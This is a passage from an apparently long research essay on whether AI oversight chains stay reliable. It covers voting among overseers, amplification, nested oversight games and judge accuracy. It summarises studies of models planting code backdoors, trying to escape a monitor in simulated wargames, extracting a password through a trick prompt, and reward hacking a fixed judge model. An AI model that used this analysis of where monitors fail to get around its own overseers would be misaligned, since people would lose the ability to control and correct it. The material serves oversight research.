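Gao and colleagues next suppose that a trusted grader checks each report with probability *p*. A checked reviewer earns a payment for matching the trusted grade, again after subtracting chance agreement, and an unchecked reviewer earns a fixed amount. Careful work is worthwhile if

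*p* × (extra payment for careful work when checked) ≥ cost of the effort.

In the code example, suppose a careful reviewer matches the trusted grade 80% of the time and so earns 0.3 when checked, while a reviewer who uses the file-name trick earns nothing. If the effort of careful reading counts as a loss of 0.03 per report, checking 10% of reports is enough to make careful reading each reviewer's best choice, whatever the others do.

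Gao and colleagues prove that paying for peer agreement on the unchecked reports does not reduce the number of checks needed under any of the general-purpose peer-prediction rules they examined. In the code example, it greatly increases that number. Careful reviewers earn 0.3 − 0.03 = 0.27 whether or not a check occurs, while reviewers who share the file-name trick earn 0.5 on each unchecked report. The checks must therefore offset the peer payments for the trick as well as the effort of careful reading. Careful reading pays better only when (1 − *p*) × 0.5 falls below 0.27, which requires checking more than 46% of reports.

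Another design needs less checking by trusted graders. Gao and colleagues describe a scheme by Luca de Alfaro and colleagues that arranges student graders in a tree. Trusted graders check only the top layer, and peer prediction provides the incentives in every layer below. If the checks give the top layer enough reason to be honest, honesty becomes the best choice for the next layer, and so on down the tree, so honest grading is the only equilibrium. The scheme requires every student to know which layer they are in, and the argument depends on the trusted graders at the top.

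## Reliability amplification and its base overseer

In a tree of graders, each layer only has to judge the one beneath it. Iterated amplification is more demanding, because each new model learns from answers that took many calls to the previous model, and a failure in any one call can spoil the answer. Paul Christiano described this problem and a possible remedy based on voting in 2016.

### How stronger agents become less reliable

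Capability amplification means using many calls to a weak agent to build a stronger, slower one. In an example from *Capability amplification* (Christiano, 2016), the weak agent doesn't know whether salt or sugar is more soluble in water. A person asks it how to measure solubility, then how much of each substance dissolves in a litre. The agent answers 360 grams for salt and 2 kilograms for sugar, so the person concludes that sugar is about six times more soluble.

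A bad answer to any of these questions could make the conclusion wrong. If an agent makes ten calls that each fail independently 1% of the time, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. An agent built from ten calls to that agent fails 63% of the time, and one more round makes failure almost certain.

Christiano is mainly concerned with failures in which an agent works against its users. A policy is the rule that determines an agent's output for each input, and a benign policy does not work against its users on any input. An agent is *ε*-close to a benign policy if its distribution over policies lies within total variation distance *ε* of a benign distribution. Total variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. Roughly, each new copy of the agent is benign with probability 1 − *ε* and otherwise an adversary.

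Reliability amplification is the problem of combining such copies into a group of similar ability that is *δ*-close to a benign policy, with *δ* much smaller than *ε*.

### A vote among three copies

Christiano's proposed procedure for a single decision works as follows:

1. Start three copies of the agent independently.
2. Let them discuss the decision.
3. Have each copy propose an action.
4. Have each copy approve as many of the three proposals as it likes.
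5. Take the action with the most approvals, choosing at random if there is a tie.

Approval voting suits tasks with many good answers. Three engineers may suggest three different repairs for the same bug, so no repair has a majority, but each engineer can see that the other two repairs would work.

If all three copies are benign, the group chooses a benign action. If two or three are adversaries, they control the vote, but this happens with a probability of only about 3*ε*². Exactly one copy is an adversary with a probability of about 3*ε*. Let *q* be the chance that its proposal then wins. The group's failure rate is approximately

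3*qε* + 3*ε*².

If the benign copies can't tell good proposals from bad ones, *q* is one third and voting doesn't reduce the failure rate. With *ε* at 1%, lowering *q* to 10% reduces the failure rate to about 0.33%, and lowering *q* to zero reduces it to 0.03%. Three copies can therefore do no better than a rate proportional to *ε*², and they reach it only if two benign copies outvote a lone adversary every time. Five copies could in principle lower the rate to about 10*ε*³, but they would have more proposals to discuss and less time to think about their own.

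In some cases, no vote among copies of an agent can make it more reliable. Suppose an agent picks at random from 99 good answers and one bad one, and copies that pick different good answers can't recognise each other's answers as good. The copies then can't tell the bad answer from the good ones, so the failure rate stays at 1%.

### The threshold at 1 in 300

Suppose a developer alternates the two procedures. Ten calls raise the failure rate from *ε* to about 10*ε*, and an ideal vote among three copies of the combined agent changes it to

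3(10*ε*)² = 300*ε*².

This is lower than *ε* only if *ε* is below 1/300, or about 0.33%. The formula is the squaring map from Gács's hierarchy with *C* = 300. The table uses exact probabilities, which put the threshold slightly higher, at 0.35%.

| Cycles completed | Start at 0.1% | Start at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 1 | 0.03% | 2.6% |
| 2 | 0.0026% | 13% |
| 3 | 0.00002% | 86% |

A chain that starts with a 0.1% failure rate becomes both more capable and more reliable, while one that starts at 1% soon fails most of the time.

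Training also adds errors, because each new model learns imperfectly from the group's answers. If training adds a failure rate *d* after every vote, and copies of the new model still fail independently, each cycle turns a failure rate of *ε* into 300*ε*² + *d*. The rate can settle only if *d* is at most 1/1,200, or about 0.083%. With *d* at 0.05%, a failure rate that starts at 0.1% settles at about 0.06%. With *d* at 0.1%, the failure rate grows from any starting point.

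Imperfect voting is a bigger obstacle. When a lone adversary wins with probability *q*, the failure rate after a cycle is about 30*qε* + 300*ε*², which exceeds *ε* whenever *q* is above 1/30. Copies that defeat a lone adversary 95% of the time would therefore lose reliability in every cycle, however low the initial failure rate. A second layer of voting can compensate. If *q* is 10%, each layer multiplies a small failure rate by about 0.3, so two layers multiply it by 0.09, which slightly more than offsets the tenfold increase from the ten calls. Two layers require nine copies of the combined agent, or 90 calls.

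Voting also costs ability, since the copies spend time arguing. Christiano's condition for the whole scheme compares the two procedures. Suppose capability amplification adds Δ′ of ability and multiplies the failure rate by *R*′, while a vote costs Δ of ability and divides the rate by *R*. Cancelling the added failures takes log *R*′/log *R* votes, so the scheme makes progress only if

Δ′/log *R*′ > Δ/log *R*.

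With ten calls and a *q* of 10%, *R*′ is 10 and *R* is about 3.3, so the ten calls must add at least 1.9 times as much ability as each vote removes. Christiano thought this condition quite plausible but far from certain. It is easier to meet if votes square the failure rate. If the rate is low enough, several rounds of capability amplification can then run between votes and can make up for the ability that the vote removes.

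### Decisions in sequence

Long tasks create another problem. Suppose three copies are designing a large program, each with its own plan, and they vote to start with the file that copy A proposes. Only A has worked out how that file fits into the rest of its design. If A later fails, the other two can't take over, so the group in effect depends on A alone. Christiano proposes that the copies agree on a shared plan that any of them could continue. This assumes that a plan can record everything the original copy had worked out.

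Puzzles whose current position is fully visible avoid this problem. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes MAKER, a system that completed a million-step task without a mistake. At each step, MAKER collects independent answers until one leads by *k* votes. If each answer is right with probability *p* and only one wrong answer competes, the odds that the right answer wins are (*p*/(1 − *p*))^*k*. With *p* at 90%, a lead of five votes gives at least a 90% chance of completing 1,000 steps without error, and a lead of eight does the same for a million steps.

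*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) proves a similar result: the number of samples per step needs to grow only logarithmically with the number of steps. It also constructs tasks in which one wrong choice rules out success and later steps don't reveal the mistake. In such tasks, the group has to get each vote right the first time.

### Recognising a good proposal

The scheme depends heavily on whether benign copies can recognise good proposals. Watts and Sokol (2026), in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, tested a method similar to Christiano's vote. One copy of a model writes an answer, and six checkers from the same or a similar model vote on it. If four approve, the system releases the answer. Otherwise, the first copy writes a new one.

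In one test, GPT-4o-mini gave a wrong answer to a mathematics problem 62% of the time when a user insisted on a wrong answer. Checkers approved 73% of right answers and 21% of wrong ones. Voting cut the failure rate to 15.6%, at 6.6 times the cost of an unchecked answer. In the other test, a trick prompt made a GPT-3.5 model reveal a password 22% of the time, and voting cut this to 3.2%.

The mathematics result shows that repeated checking can work even when most of a model's answers are wrong, whereas a majority vote between right and wrong answers needs copies that are usually right. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that repeated checking can help whenever checkers accept right answers more often than wrong ones. The mathematics test was also favourable to the checkers, because they saw the problem and the final answer but not the user's misleading argument, whereas in the password test they saw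 the trick prompt.

A small advantage in judgement can be enough for a reliable majority vote if the errors are independent. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) considers copies that compare proposals in pairs and choose the better one slightly more than half the time. The bound on sampling error in majority-vote labels also applies here, so if copies are right 60% of the time, 231 comparisons bring the majority's chance of error below 1%. The comparisons only select among the copies' proposals, so at least one copy has to propose a good action.

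Watts and Sokol show that their method can reach any failure rate above zero as long as some safe answer wins approval more often than every unsafe one. They acknowledge that nobody can guarantee this when the number of possible answers is enormous. Their data also suggest that some bad answers are much more convincing than others. If all the bad answers to the mathematics problem were equally convincing, each tenfold cut in failures would add about 3.8 times the cost of an unchecked answer. Accounting for these differences raises this to 9.9 times.

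Recognition also depends on the copies having similar abilities. In a discussion between two people and a malicious superintelligence, the superintelligence would probably get its way with only one vote. A clever adversary can tip the vote between the two benign proposals towards one with a flaw that the benign copies can't see, without winning approval for its own proposal. About 3*ε* of groups contain an adversary, so this could undo much of the gain. Copies of a single model should have roughly equal abilities, but they are also likely to fail on the same inputs.

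### When every copy fails on the same input

The calculations so far require failure to be rare on every input, which a low average doesn't guarantee. Suppose an agent fails on 0.1% of requests, but these all belong to one unusual type on which every copy fails. The average failure rate is below 1/300, but voting removes none of these failures. A task that takes ten calls includes such a request about 1% of the time, and a task built from ten of those includes one about 10% of the time. The failure rate therefore rises almost tenfold in each cycle, even though it starts at the same value as in the successful column of the table.

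Extra votes also make a wrong majority more certain, as they do in majority-vote training. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) similarly proves that repeated independent checks make a fallible checker's verdict more consistent without changing which claims it tends to accept. A false claim that it usually accepts therefore becomes almost certain to pass.

*LEAD* (2026) reports this failure in puzzle experiments. Voting at every step worked on puzzles like Tower of Hanoi, where errors are rare throughout, but failed on Checkers Jumping, where some steps are much harder than others. On those steps, the copies kept agreeing on the same wrong answer, so extra votes didn't help. Combining evidence across several steps rescued many of these runs, so some errors can be corrected even when voting on a single step fails.

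Training can create shared failures. *Augur* (2026) considers student models trained to imitate one teacher. If each of three students independently reproduces the teacher's answer 99% of the time, all three do so on 97% of questions, so the accuracy of their majority vote is within three percentage points of the teacher's. The better the students imitate the teacher, the less voting can correct. This is a problem for iterated amplification because each cycle trains a model to imitate the previous group. *Augur* uses critics from a different model family to reduce the overlap in errors.

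*More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) found only a modest benefit from using three redundant agents to identify hazards. Their vote protected the system against the weakest agent but did not clearly outperform the best one.

### Security amplification

Christiano addresses the problem of shared failures in a separate proposal called security amplification, which aims to build a group of agents that is harder to attack than any of its members. An attack is an input that makes an agent stop cooperating, such as a manipulative argument that would persuade every copy of the agent.

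The proposed method, meta-execution, divides an input so that no copy of the agent has to read all of it. Suppose the agent fails whenever it reads the phrase "not playing solitaire". One copy might receive only a reference to a sentence and ask other copies about individual words and how they fit together. The copies could then work out what the sentence means without any of them reading the phrase. An attacker would have to steer their discussion until one of them produced it.

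To make "harder to attack" precise, Christiano defines the complexity of a question *Q* as

*k*(*Q*) = −log *μ*(*Q*),

where *μ*(*Q*) is the probability that a person using a mixture of random methods would come up with *Q*. One method, used half the time, is to think of a random question and then pick a subquestion that arises while answering it. Elaborate questions are improbable under *μ* and so have high complexity.

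The hope is that the group can break every question into pieces simpler than the simplest attack on a single copy. A piece is simpler than the original question if many different questions could have led to it. With 16 pieces per question, no single question can account for more than 1/32 of the total probability of the questions that could produce a given piece, so each piece must leave out about five bits of information about the original.

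The smallest pieces still have to be safe, and people can partly test whether they are. Christiano estimates that ten people could try about two million random questions a year, and more selective searching would find attacks faster. Christiano felt fairly comfortable assuming that 10⁸ random questions would contain no attack on a careful overseer, but not assuming the same of 10³⁰.

The method has serious drawbacks. A translator who sees a whole French sentence can use an intuitive grasp of the language, which is lost when each copy sees only a fragment. Some bad arguments might also remain convincing at every level of examination. Even if meta-execution worked, it would remove only weaknesses inherited from people, and training can introduce new ones. Christiano later added that meta-execution can't work on its own, so the objection about shared failures still has no demonstrated answer.

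### What the base overseer supplies

The base overseer's failure rate must start below the threshold. Whether a person meets this requirement depends on what counts as a failure. Christiano's example is someone with an irresistible urge to cause harm on one day in a million, which is far below 1/300. Ordinary mistakes are much more common, and the scheme must also remove any that could ruin a final answer.

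The base overseer's judgement also defines the chain's goal. *Capability amplification* starts from an agent ∅ that does nothing and a person *H* with the usual tools. The first amplified agent, ∅⁺, is *H* working without help. The next, ∅⁺⁺, is *H* with access to ∅⁺, which itself calls only *H*. Each later level is built the same way, so even the strongest agent is defined by a very large number of calls to *H*. Voting can remove *H*'s occasional lapses, but if *H* consistently holds a mistaken belief, that belief may pass into every level.

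Christiano and colleagues explain that a person must take part in training because nothing else defines a good answer. The person sets the standard implicitly by dividing questions into subquestions and combining the answers, which involves value judgements as well as facts. A second model, *H*′, does most of this work by learning to predict the person's choices. In the experiments, *H*′ learned from tens of thousands of examples, whereas training a model on correct answers to the full tasks took tens of millions. As the main model improves, its answers to subquestions change, so *H*′ has to keep learning how the person would respond.

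People could therefore stop doing most of the work during training, and perhaps all of it afterwards. The chain would then keep applying the standard it had learned, including any mistakes, with no new information about what people want.

Some information can come only from a person. Christiano imagines someone whose brain encodes a random function of bit sequences, so the only way to evaluate the function is to read that person a sequence at one bit per second. A procedure that runs for *N* seconds cannot learn the function's value for a sequence longer than *N* bits, however many copies it uses. Preferences that people would form only after years of reflection might be similar. Christiano thinks this gap is tolerable if the agent understands enough to stay under human control and learn more later. That requires people to remain available to correct it, even if they no longer supervise each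 step.

### Experiments with a failing overseer

The 2018 experiments by Christiano and colleagues did not test what happens when the overseer fails. They trained models on five artificial tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a 64-point network. A program replaced the human overseer and always divided the questions correctly. The models learned almost as quickly as models trained on true answers, which shows that amplification can work with a reliable base overseer.

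Richard Möhn then set out to add failures to the same system and find out when amplification and training increase or reduce them. In his first report, *Training a tiny SupAmp model on easy tasks* (Möhn, 2020), a small model learned to be more reliable than the overseer that trained it. The overseer consisted of a model predicting *H*'s choices and copies of the small model. A plausible explanation is that random errors follow no pattern, so a model that learns the general rule tends to ignore them. It would probably still learn a systematic error.

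Möhn described this as the one encouraging result. The other results either confirmed what Möhn expected or were useless because of mistakes in the experiments. Möhn left the field later that year, before completing planned reinforcement learning experiments that would have tested another possible source of reliability. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and an overseer gives a wrong reward 1% of the time, the average reward for any action changes by at most 0.01. A model trained on that reward should therefore still avoid actions that the overseer normally penalises heavily.

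The later work on checkers, puzzles and redundant agents tests parts of this scheme, but none of those experiments trains a new model on the group's answers and repeats the whole cycle. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) still lists as an open question when interactions between agents amplify or dampen errors. A direct test would give the base overseer a known failure rate, above the predicted threshold in some runs and below it in others, and measure whether reliability diverges over several cycles.

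## Whether error rates stay below a threshold as tasks get harder

Anyone running such a test would also have to decide how much harder the work becomes in each cycle. The threshold theorems don't address this question because they assume that each part's fault rate stays constant as the system grows. Each cell takes the same majority of three whether the grid has a hundred cells or a billion. In a chain of AI overseers, the work gets harder. The first model reads short functions, and a later one judges programs that no engineer can follow, so the later model's error rate may be much higher.

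If three overseers vote and their errors are independent, the formula for overseers who poll three random peers applies here too. Voting turns a 5% error rate into about 0.7%, but a 60% error rate into about 65%. Taking the majority of three such majorities, which uses nine overseers, gives 0.016% and 72%. Redundancy therefore increases errors once the typical overseer is wrong more than half the time. One half is the highest possible threshold, because it assumes that nothing else goes wrong. In the amplification example, where each cycle also multiplied failures, the threshold was about 1 in 300.

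For some tasks, the error rate does not depend on difficulty. A program that compares two files is as reliable on long files as on short ones, so the theorems' premise holds. For other tasks, any given overseer does worse as the work gets harder, but the error rate along the chain stays level if each new overseer is enough stronger to compensate. If difficulty grows faster than the overseers' ability, the error rate eventually passes the threshold, however low it was at the start.

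### Oversight as a rated game

Engels and colleagues model oversight as a game between a Guard, which tries to keep a system under control, and a usually more capable opponent, which tries to defeat it. They rate the players with Elo scores, the system used in chess. A Guard rated *E*_G beats an opponent rated *E*_H with probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*E*_H − *E*_G)/400)).

A Guard has a 50% chance of winning when its rating equals its opponent's, and a 91% chance when it leads by 400 points. Suppose the first Guard in a chain has a 400-point lead, and the lead shrinks by 100 points with each level. The table compares a single Guard with a majority vote of three independent Guards.

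| Level | Guard's lead | One Guard fails | Majority of three fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 9% | 2% |
| 1 | 300 | 15% | 6% |
| 2 | 200 | 24% | 15% |
| 3 | 100 | 36% | 30% |
| 4 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | −100 | 64% | 70% |

Voting removes about three quarters of the failures at level 0 but less than a fifth at level 3.

Whether the Guards lose ground depends on how general ability translates into skill at the game. Engels and colleagues assume a line with two plateaus. If *g* is a model's general rating, its rating in the game is

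- *E*₁ when *g* is at most *g*₁,
- *E*₁ + *α*(*g* − *g*₁) when *g* is between *g*₁ and *g*₂,
- *E*₂ when *g* is at least *g*₂.

Models on the lower plateau are too weak to play properly. Extra ability brings no benefit on the upper plateau, as in noughts and crosses, where two perfect players always draw. Between the plateaus, *α* is the number of points of game skill a model gains for each point of general ability.

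The researchers took general ratings from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models, and first tested the idea on a counting game. Players take turns adding one to four to a total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The results roughly followed the predicted curve, with the strongest models' performance levelling off once they had found the perfect strategy.

### Four oversight games

Engels and colleagues then had models play four games that resemble oversight. In Debate, the Guard is a judge who hears two models defend opposing answers over three rounds. Mafia is a party game in which five villagers, the Guards, try to identify one hidden opponent. In Backdoor Code, the Guard inspects a program for a planted flaw. In Wargames, the Guard monitors a simulated AI system that tries to escape from a fictional company, while a third model narrates the outcome.

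The last column gives the estimated chance that a chain of Guards, using the best number of steps, successfully oversees an opponent whose general rating is 400 points above the first Guard's.

| Game | Guards, as general ability rises | Opponents, as general ability rises | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | improve | stay about the same | 51.7% |
| Mafia | improve faster than opponents | improve | 13.5% |
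| Backdoor Code | improve slightly | improve steeply | 10.0% |
| Wargames | improve | stay about the same | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% is much higher than the other figures but barely better than chance, since a judge who picks a side at random wins half the time. It is more encouraging that, on three of four sets of questions, stronger models made better judges but no more successful debaters.

Backdoor Code shows the opposite pattern. Stronger models were more likely to plant a flaw that worked, but their working flaws were no harder to detect than those of weaker models, so the result is less alarming than it first appears.

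### When more steps help

In nested oversight, a Guard checks a model somewhat stronger than itself, which then becomes the next Guard. Every step has to succeed, so the chance that a chain of *n* steps works is the product

*p*_win(*n*) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ.

Smaller steps make each game easier for the Guard but add more games that it could lose. The trade-off is simplest when Guards and opponents both gain one point of game skill for each point of general ability. If *D* is the general-rating gap between the first Guard and the final opponent, and *A* is a Guard's lead over an opponent of equal general ability, then

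*p*_win(*n*) = [1 + 10^((*D*/*n* − *A*)/400)]^(−*n*).

The table applies this formula to a gap of 800 points.

| Steps | *A* = 400 | *A* = 200 | *A* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 3.1% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 25% | 5.8% | 0.8% |
| 3 | 32% | 6.7% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 33% | 6.3% | 0.3% |
| 8 | 27% | 2.8% | 0.03% |

More steps help when the game gives Guards an advantage over equally able opponents. Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is best when this advantage, *A*, is zero, and their calculations suggest the same when the opponent has the advantage. As the Guard's advantage becomes very large, the best step size approaches 174 points, so a 1,500-point gap is best divided into about nine steps.

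When Guards gain more from general ability than their opponents do, as in Debate, Mafia and Wargames, the best number of steps increases with the gap. In Backdoor Code, two steps are best over a middle range of gaps, but one step is better for larger gaps because the opponents' skill rises faster than the Guards'.

Nothing in such a chain corrects a failed step, whereas in Gács's hierarchy each level repairs damage from the level below. A designer could add redundancy by taking a majority vote of three independent Guards at each step. In the four-step chain with *A* = 400, where each Guard wins 76% of the time, this would raise the chance of success from 33% to 53%. In the one-step chain, where the Guard wins only 9% of the time, it would lower the chance of success to 2%.

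### What the estimates leave out

The calculation assumes that the first Guard is reliable and that each model that passes a check can be fully trusted from then on, although passing shows only that the previous Guard found no problem. It also treats the steps as independent, but Engels and colleagues acknowledge that a mistake at one step could make later mistakes more or less likely.

The researchers also used models that are now old, such as GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3, and ran most of the experiments between February and April 2025. The weakest and strongest models were only 274 points apart, so the figures for a 400-point gap are extrapolated from the fitted lines. The percentages are therefore a poor forecast for current models. The finding that the balance between Guards and opponents varies greatly from game to game is more likely to hold.

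A chain that is used repeatedly must meet an even higher standard. If each use has a probability *q* of failing, and one failure means permanent loss of control, the chance of having avoided failure falls to one half after ln(½)/ln(1 − *q*) uses. When *q* is 10%, that is between six and seven uses.

### How AI judges do on harder work

Experiments with newer models also find that judges become less accurate on harder work. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six language models could judge whether AI agents had called the right software tools in the right order. It made requests harder by wording them more vaguely, without changing the correct sequence of calls. The judges' agreement with a rule-based scorer fell as difficulty rose, and it fell 1.5 times as fast when the judges had no reference answer. On hard requests without a reference, all six scored between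 77% and 82%, regardless of size.

These scores include partial credit, so they don't translate directly into a rate of wrong verdicts. A vague request may also leave out something the judge needs to know, which would help explain why larger models had so little advantage. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found a similar drop in GLM-5.3's accuracy, from 98% on items the benchmark classed as nearly agreed to 62% on those classed as ambiguous.

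Mathematical proofs are a better test of difficulty because ambiguity matters less. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 888 expert-marked proofs that AI models had written for undergraduate and doctoral problems. The table shows results for four of the judges.

| Judge | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest setting | 78.9% | 73.3% |
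| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% |

Opus 4.8 accepts 62% of invalid proofs, even though it is right about 67% of the time when valid and invalid proofs count equally. If every invalid proof had a 62% chance of passing each check, a majority vote of three independent checks would accept 68% of them. An overseer's average error rate can therefore be below the threshold for voting to help, while its error rate on the cases that matter most is above it.

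The researchers chose proofs that were hard to judge, so ordinary proofs should produce fewer errors. Newer models may do better on both kinds. But the table may overstate the judges' accuracy. When Kong and colleagues required a judge to identify the mistake as well as reject the proof, GPT-5.5's success on invalid proofs fell from 73.3% to 55.1%.

A stricter rule than majority voting can help when judges accept too many wrong answers. Kong and colleagues trained their own verifier and accepted a proof only if all eight of its checks approved. On 94 proofs not used in training, this raised the share of invalid proofs rejected from 77% to 85%, while the share of valid proofs accepted fell only from 81.4% to 79.4%. If the eight checks had been independent and every proof equally hard, the rule would have accepted almost no invalid proofs and only about 19% of valid ones. The actual changes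 were much smaller, which shows that the checks usually agreed, even when they were wrong.

### When the judged model is stronger

A stronger model can be harder to judge even if the task stays the same. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that AI verifiers miss more of the errors that stronger models make. Weaker models more often make obvious mistakes, such as contradicting themselves.

Training a model to satisfy a fixed judge can increase the judge's error rate. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics problems, with rewards from a smaller, fixed judge model. The trained model started slightly behind the judge at solving the problems but soon overtook it. As training went on, the judge's verdicts became less accurate, and the trained model's accuracy eventually fell while its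 reward kept rising. Adding a critic to argue against each solution kept the judge accurate for much longer.

Whether the gap in ability causes the decline is less clear. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small models against different judges in 12 pairings. Judges that were initially better at telling right answers from wrong ones eventually failed less badly (correlation −0.69). The gap between judge and model was a weaker predictor (−0.30), and its margin of error included zero. In one preplanned comparison, the judge with the larger lead over its model failed 3.5 times sooner. But 12 pairings are too few to separate the two explanations, and almost all the judges were at least as large as the models they judged.

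Wang's strongest judge initially accepted 16% or 22% of wrong answers, depending on the model it judged. By late in training, it accepted 47% or 54%, although the problems had not become harder. A developer who measures an overseer's error rate before training therefore can't assume the rate will stay the same.

A critic model can partly compensate for a weak judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), Gemini 3 Flash judged Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers to logic puzzles. Flash could solve 12.5% of the puzzles itself, while Pro could solve 62.5%. Adding a critic raised the judge's score by 14 points on a measure that gives equal weight to right and wrong answers. Critics helped in three of the five pairings tested. In all three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked what the critic said.

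### How fast the tasks grow

Overseers have to improve as fast as the work they check gets harder. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, provides a rough measure of that pace in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task the model is predicted to complete half the time, where length is how long the task takes a human expert. METR calculates the horizon by testing models on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, then fitting a curve that relates success to task length.

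*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's original measurements showed these horizons doubling every four months, or growing eightfold a year, and that an update in November 2026 found some capabilities still improving exponentially. The update added tasks that take people far longer, after METR had warned in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. The update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also reports that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

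The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times, which changed the doubling time by less than 10%. If those times were systematically wrong by as much as they vary between people, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

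These figures measure how well models do tasks, not how well they check them. Suppose that beyond some task length, its checking horizon, an overseer misjudges faulty work more often than not. If that horizon is now four times the length of the tasks it reviews, the overseer has a comfortable margin. But if the tasks double in length every four months and the horizon doubles every five, the margin halves every 20 months and is gone after 40. If both double at the same rate, the margin lasts indefinitely.

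At its 50% horizon, a model fails as often as it succeeds, however long that horizon is. If an overseer of such work had the error rates that Kong and colleagues measured for GPT-5.5 on proofs, about a quarter of the work it approved would be wrong. With the rates for Opus 4.8, 39% would be wrong.

### Where checking is easier than doing

There are two good reasons to think that overseers can keep up as tasks get harder. Checking an answer is often easier than producing it, and overseers can use the same advances as the models they check. The first reason is strongest where an automatic test or a machine-checked proof can show whether an answer is correct, because the reliability of the check need not depend on how hard the answer was to find.

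Written mathematics offers some support too. *Hard2Verify* (2025) found that, on difficult problems, models judged steps correctly more often than they wrote those steps correctly. This advantage is meaningful because a model that approved every step would score the same on both measures.

Overseers may not need to be as strong as the models they check. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) found that specialised prompts let a 35-billion-parameter open model judge Olympiad-level proofs about as well as Gemini 3.1 Pro. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), the best cheap open models matched frontier judges on pass-or-fail grading at 1–10% of the cost.

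Matching a frontier judge's grades shows accuracy only if that judge is accurate. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that human graders gave Claude Opus 4.6 a score of 47.0% for its proofs on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave it 66.1%, while GPT-5.4's score matched the human one.

Older models can also help assess newer ones by comparing their answers. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) used models from one half-year to judge models from the next. Comparing pairs of answers predicted the newer models' general capability better than scoring each answer separately, and the choice of judge made little difference. This is useful for a chain in which each overseer is one generation behind the model it oversees, but knowing which of two models is better does not establish that the better model's work is correct.

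On 31 doctoral-level problems, Kong and colleagues found that models that wrote better proofs were usually better at rejecting invalid ones (rank correlation 0.78). But some of the best provers also rejected many valid proofs, so proving ability correlated only weakly (0.21) with overall accuracy as a judge.

The evidence that error rates stay below a threshold is weakest for tasks that depend on judgement and have no quick test of success. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Overseers of AI research would need to make similar judgements, such as whether an experiment tests what it is meant to test.

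People at the start of the chain also improve more slowly than models. An earlier study found that people working with a language model answered questions better than either could alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data and found that part of this success probably came from people knowing things the model did not. On factual questions, participants who talked with the model for more than one turn were less likely to answer correctly, so questioning the model further may not explain their success. People's advantage in knowledge shrinks as models learn more.

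## Errors that AI overseers share

Voting among overseers removes errors only if the overseers go wrong on different cases. Their errors are independent if learning that one overseer is wrong about a case doesn't change the chance that another is. Two overseers that each err 5% of the time are then both wrong on 0.25% of cases. Errors are weakly dependent if they coincide more often than this, but each added overseer still makes it much less likely that the whole group is wrong. Errors are shared if the chance that the whole group is wrong stays above some fixed level greater than zero, however large the group grows.

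The theorems on noisy automata hold for independent and weakly dependent errors, because they require only that the chance of a group of cells failing together shrinks quickly as the group grows. They don't cover errors that AI overseers share, which can come from a false claim in every model's training data or a case too hard for all of them.

### The floor under a vote

If every overseer is wrong about a case, any vote among them is wrong too. If this happens with probability *c*, the majority is wrong with probability at least *c*, however many overseers vote.

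Suppose each overseer errs on 5% of cases, and 1% of cases defeat every overseer. On the remaining 99%, the overseers err independently at a rate *q*. Since 0.01 + 0.99*q* = 0.05, *q* is about 4%. A majority of three is then wrong with probability

*c* + (1 − *c*)(3*q*² − 2*q*³) ≈ 1.5%.

| Overseers | Error if all errors are independent | Error if 1% of cases defeat everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
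| 3 | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| 101 | effectively 0% | 1.0% |

The first two extra overseers remove 3.5 percentage points of error, and the next 98 remove only half a point.

Voting can stop helping even when some overseers are right. *Odds Law* proves that as the number of votes grows, the majority's error rate approaches the share of situations in which a typical overseer is more likely to be wrong than right.

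The correlation between two overseers' errors is easier to measure than this share, but it doesn't determine the floor. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) gives an example with a 5.5% error rate and a correlation of 0.12. If the correlation comes from a common cause that affects every overseer, the floor is 0.7%, but the same two numbers also allow a floor as high as 3.1%.

### How often models make the same mistake

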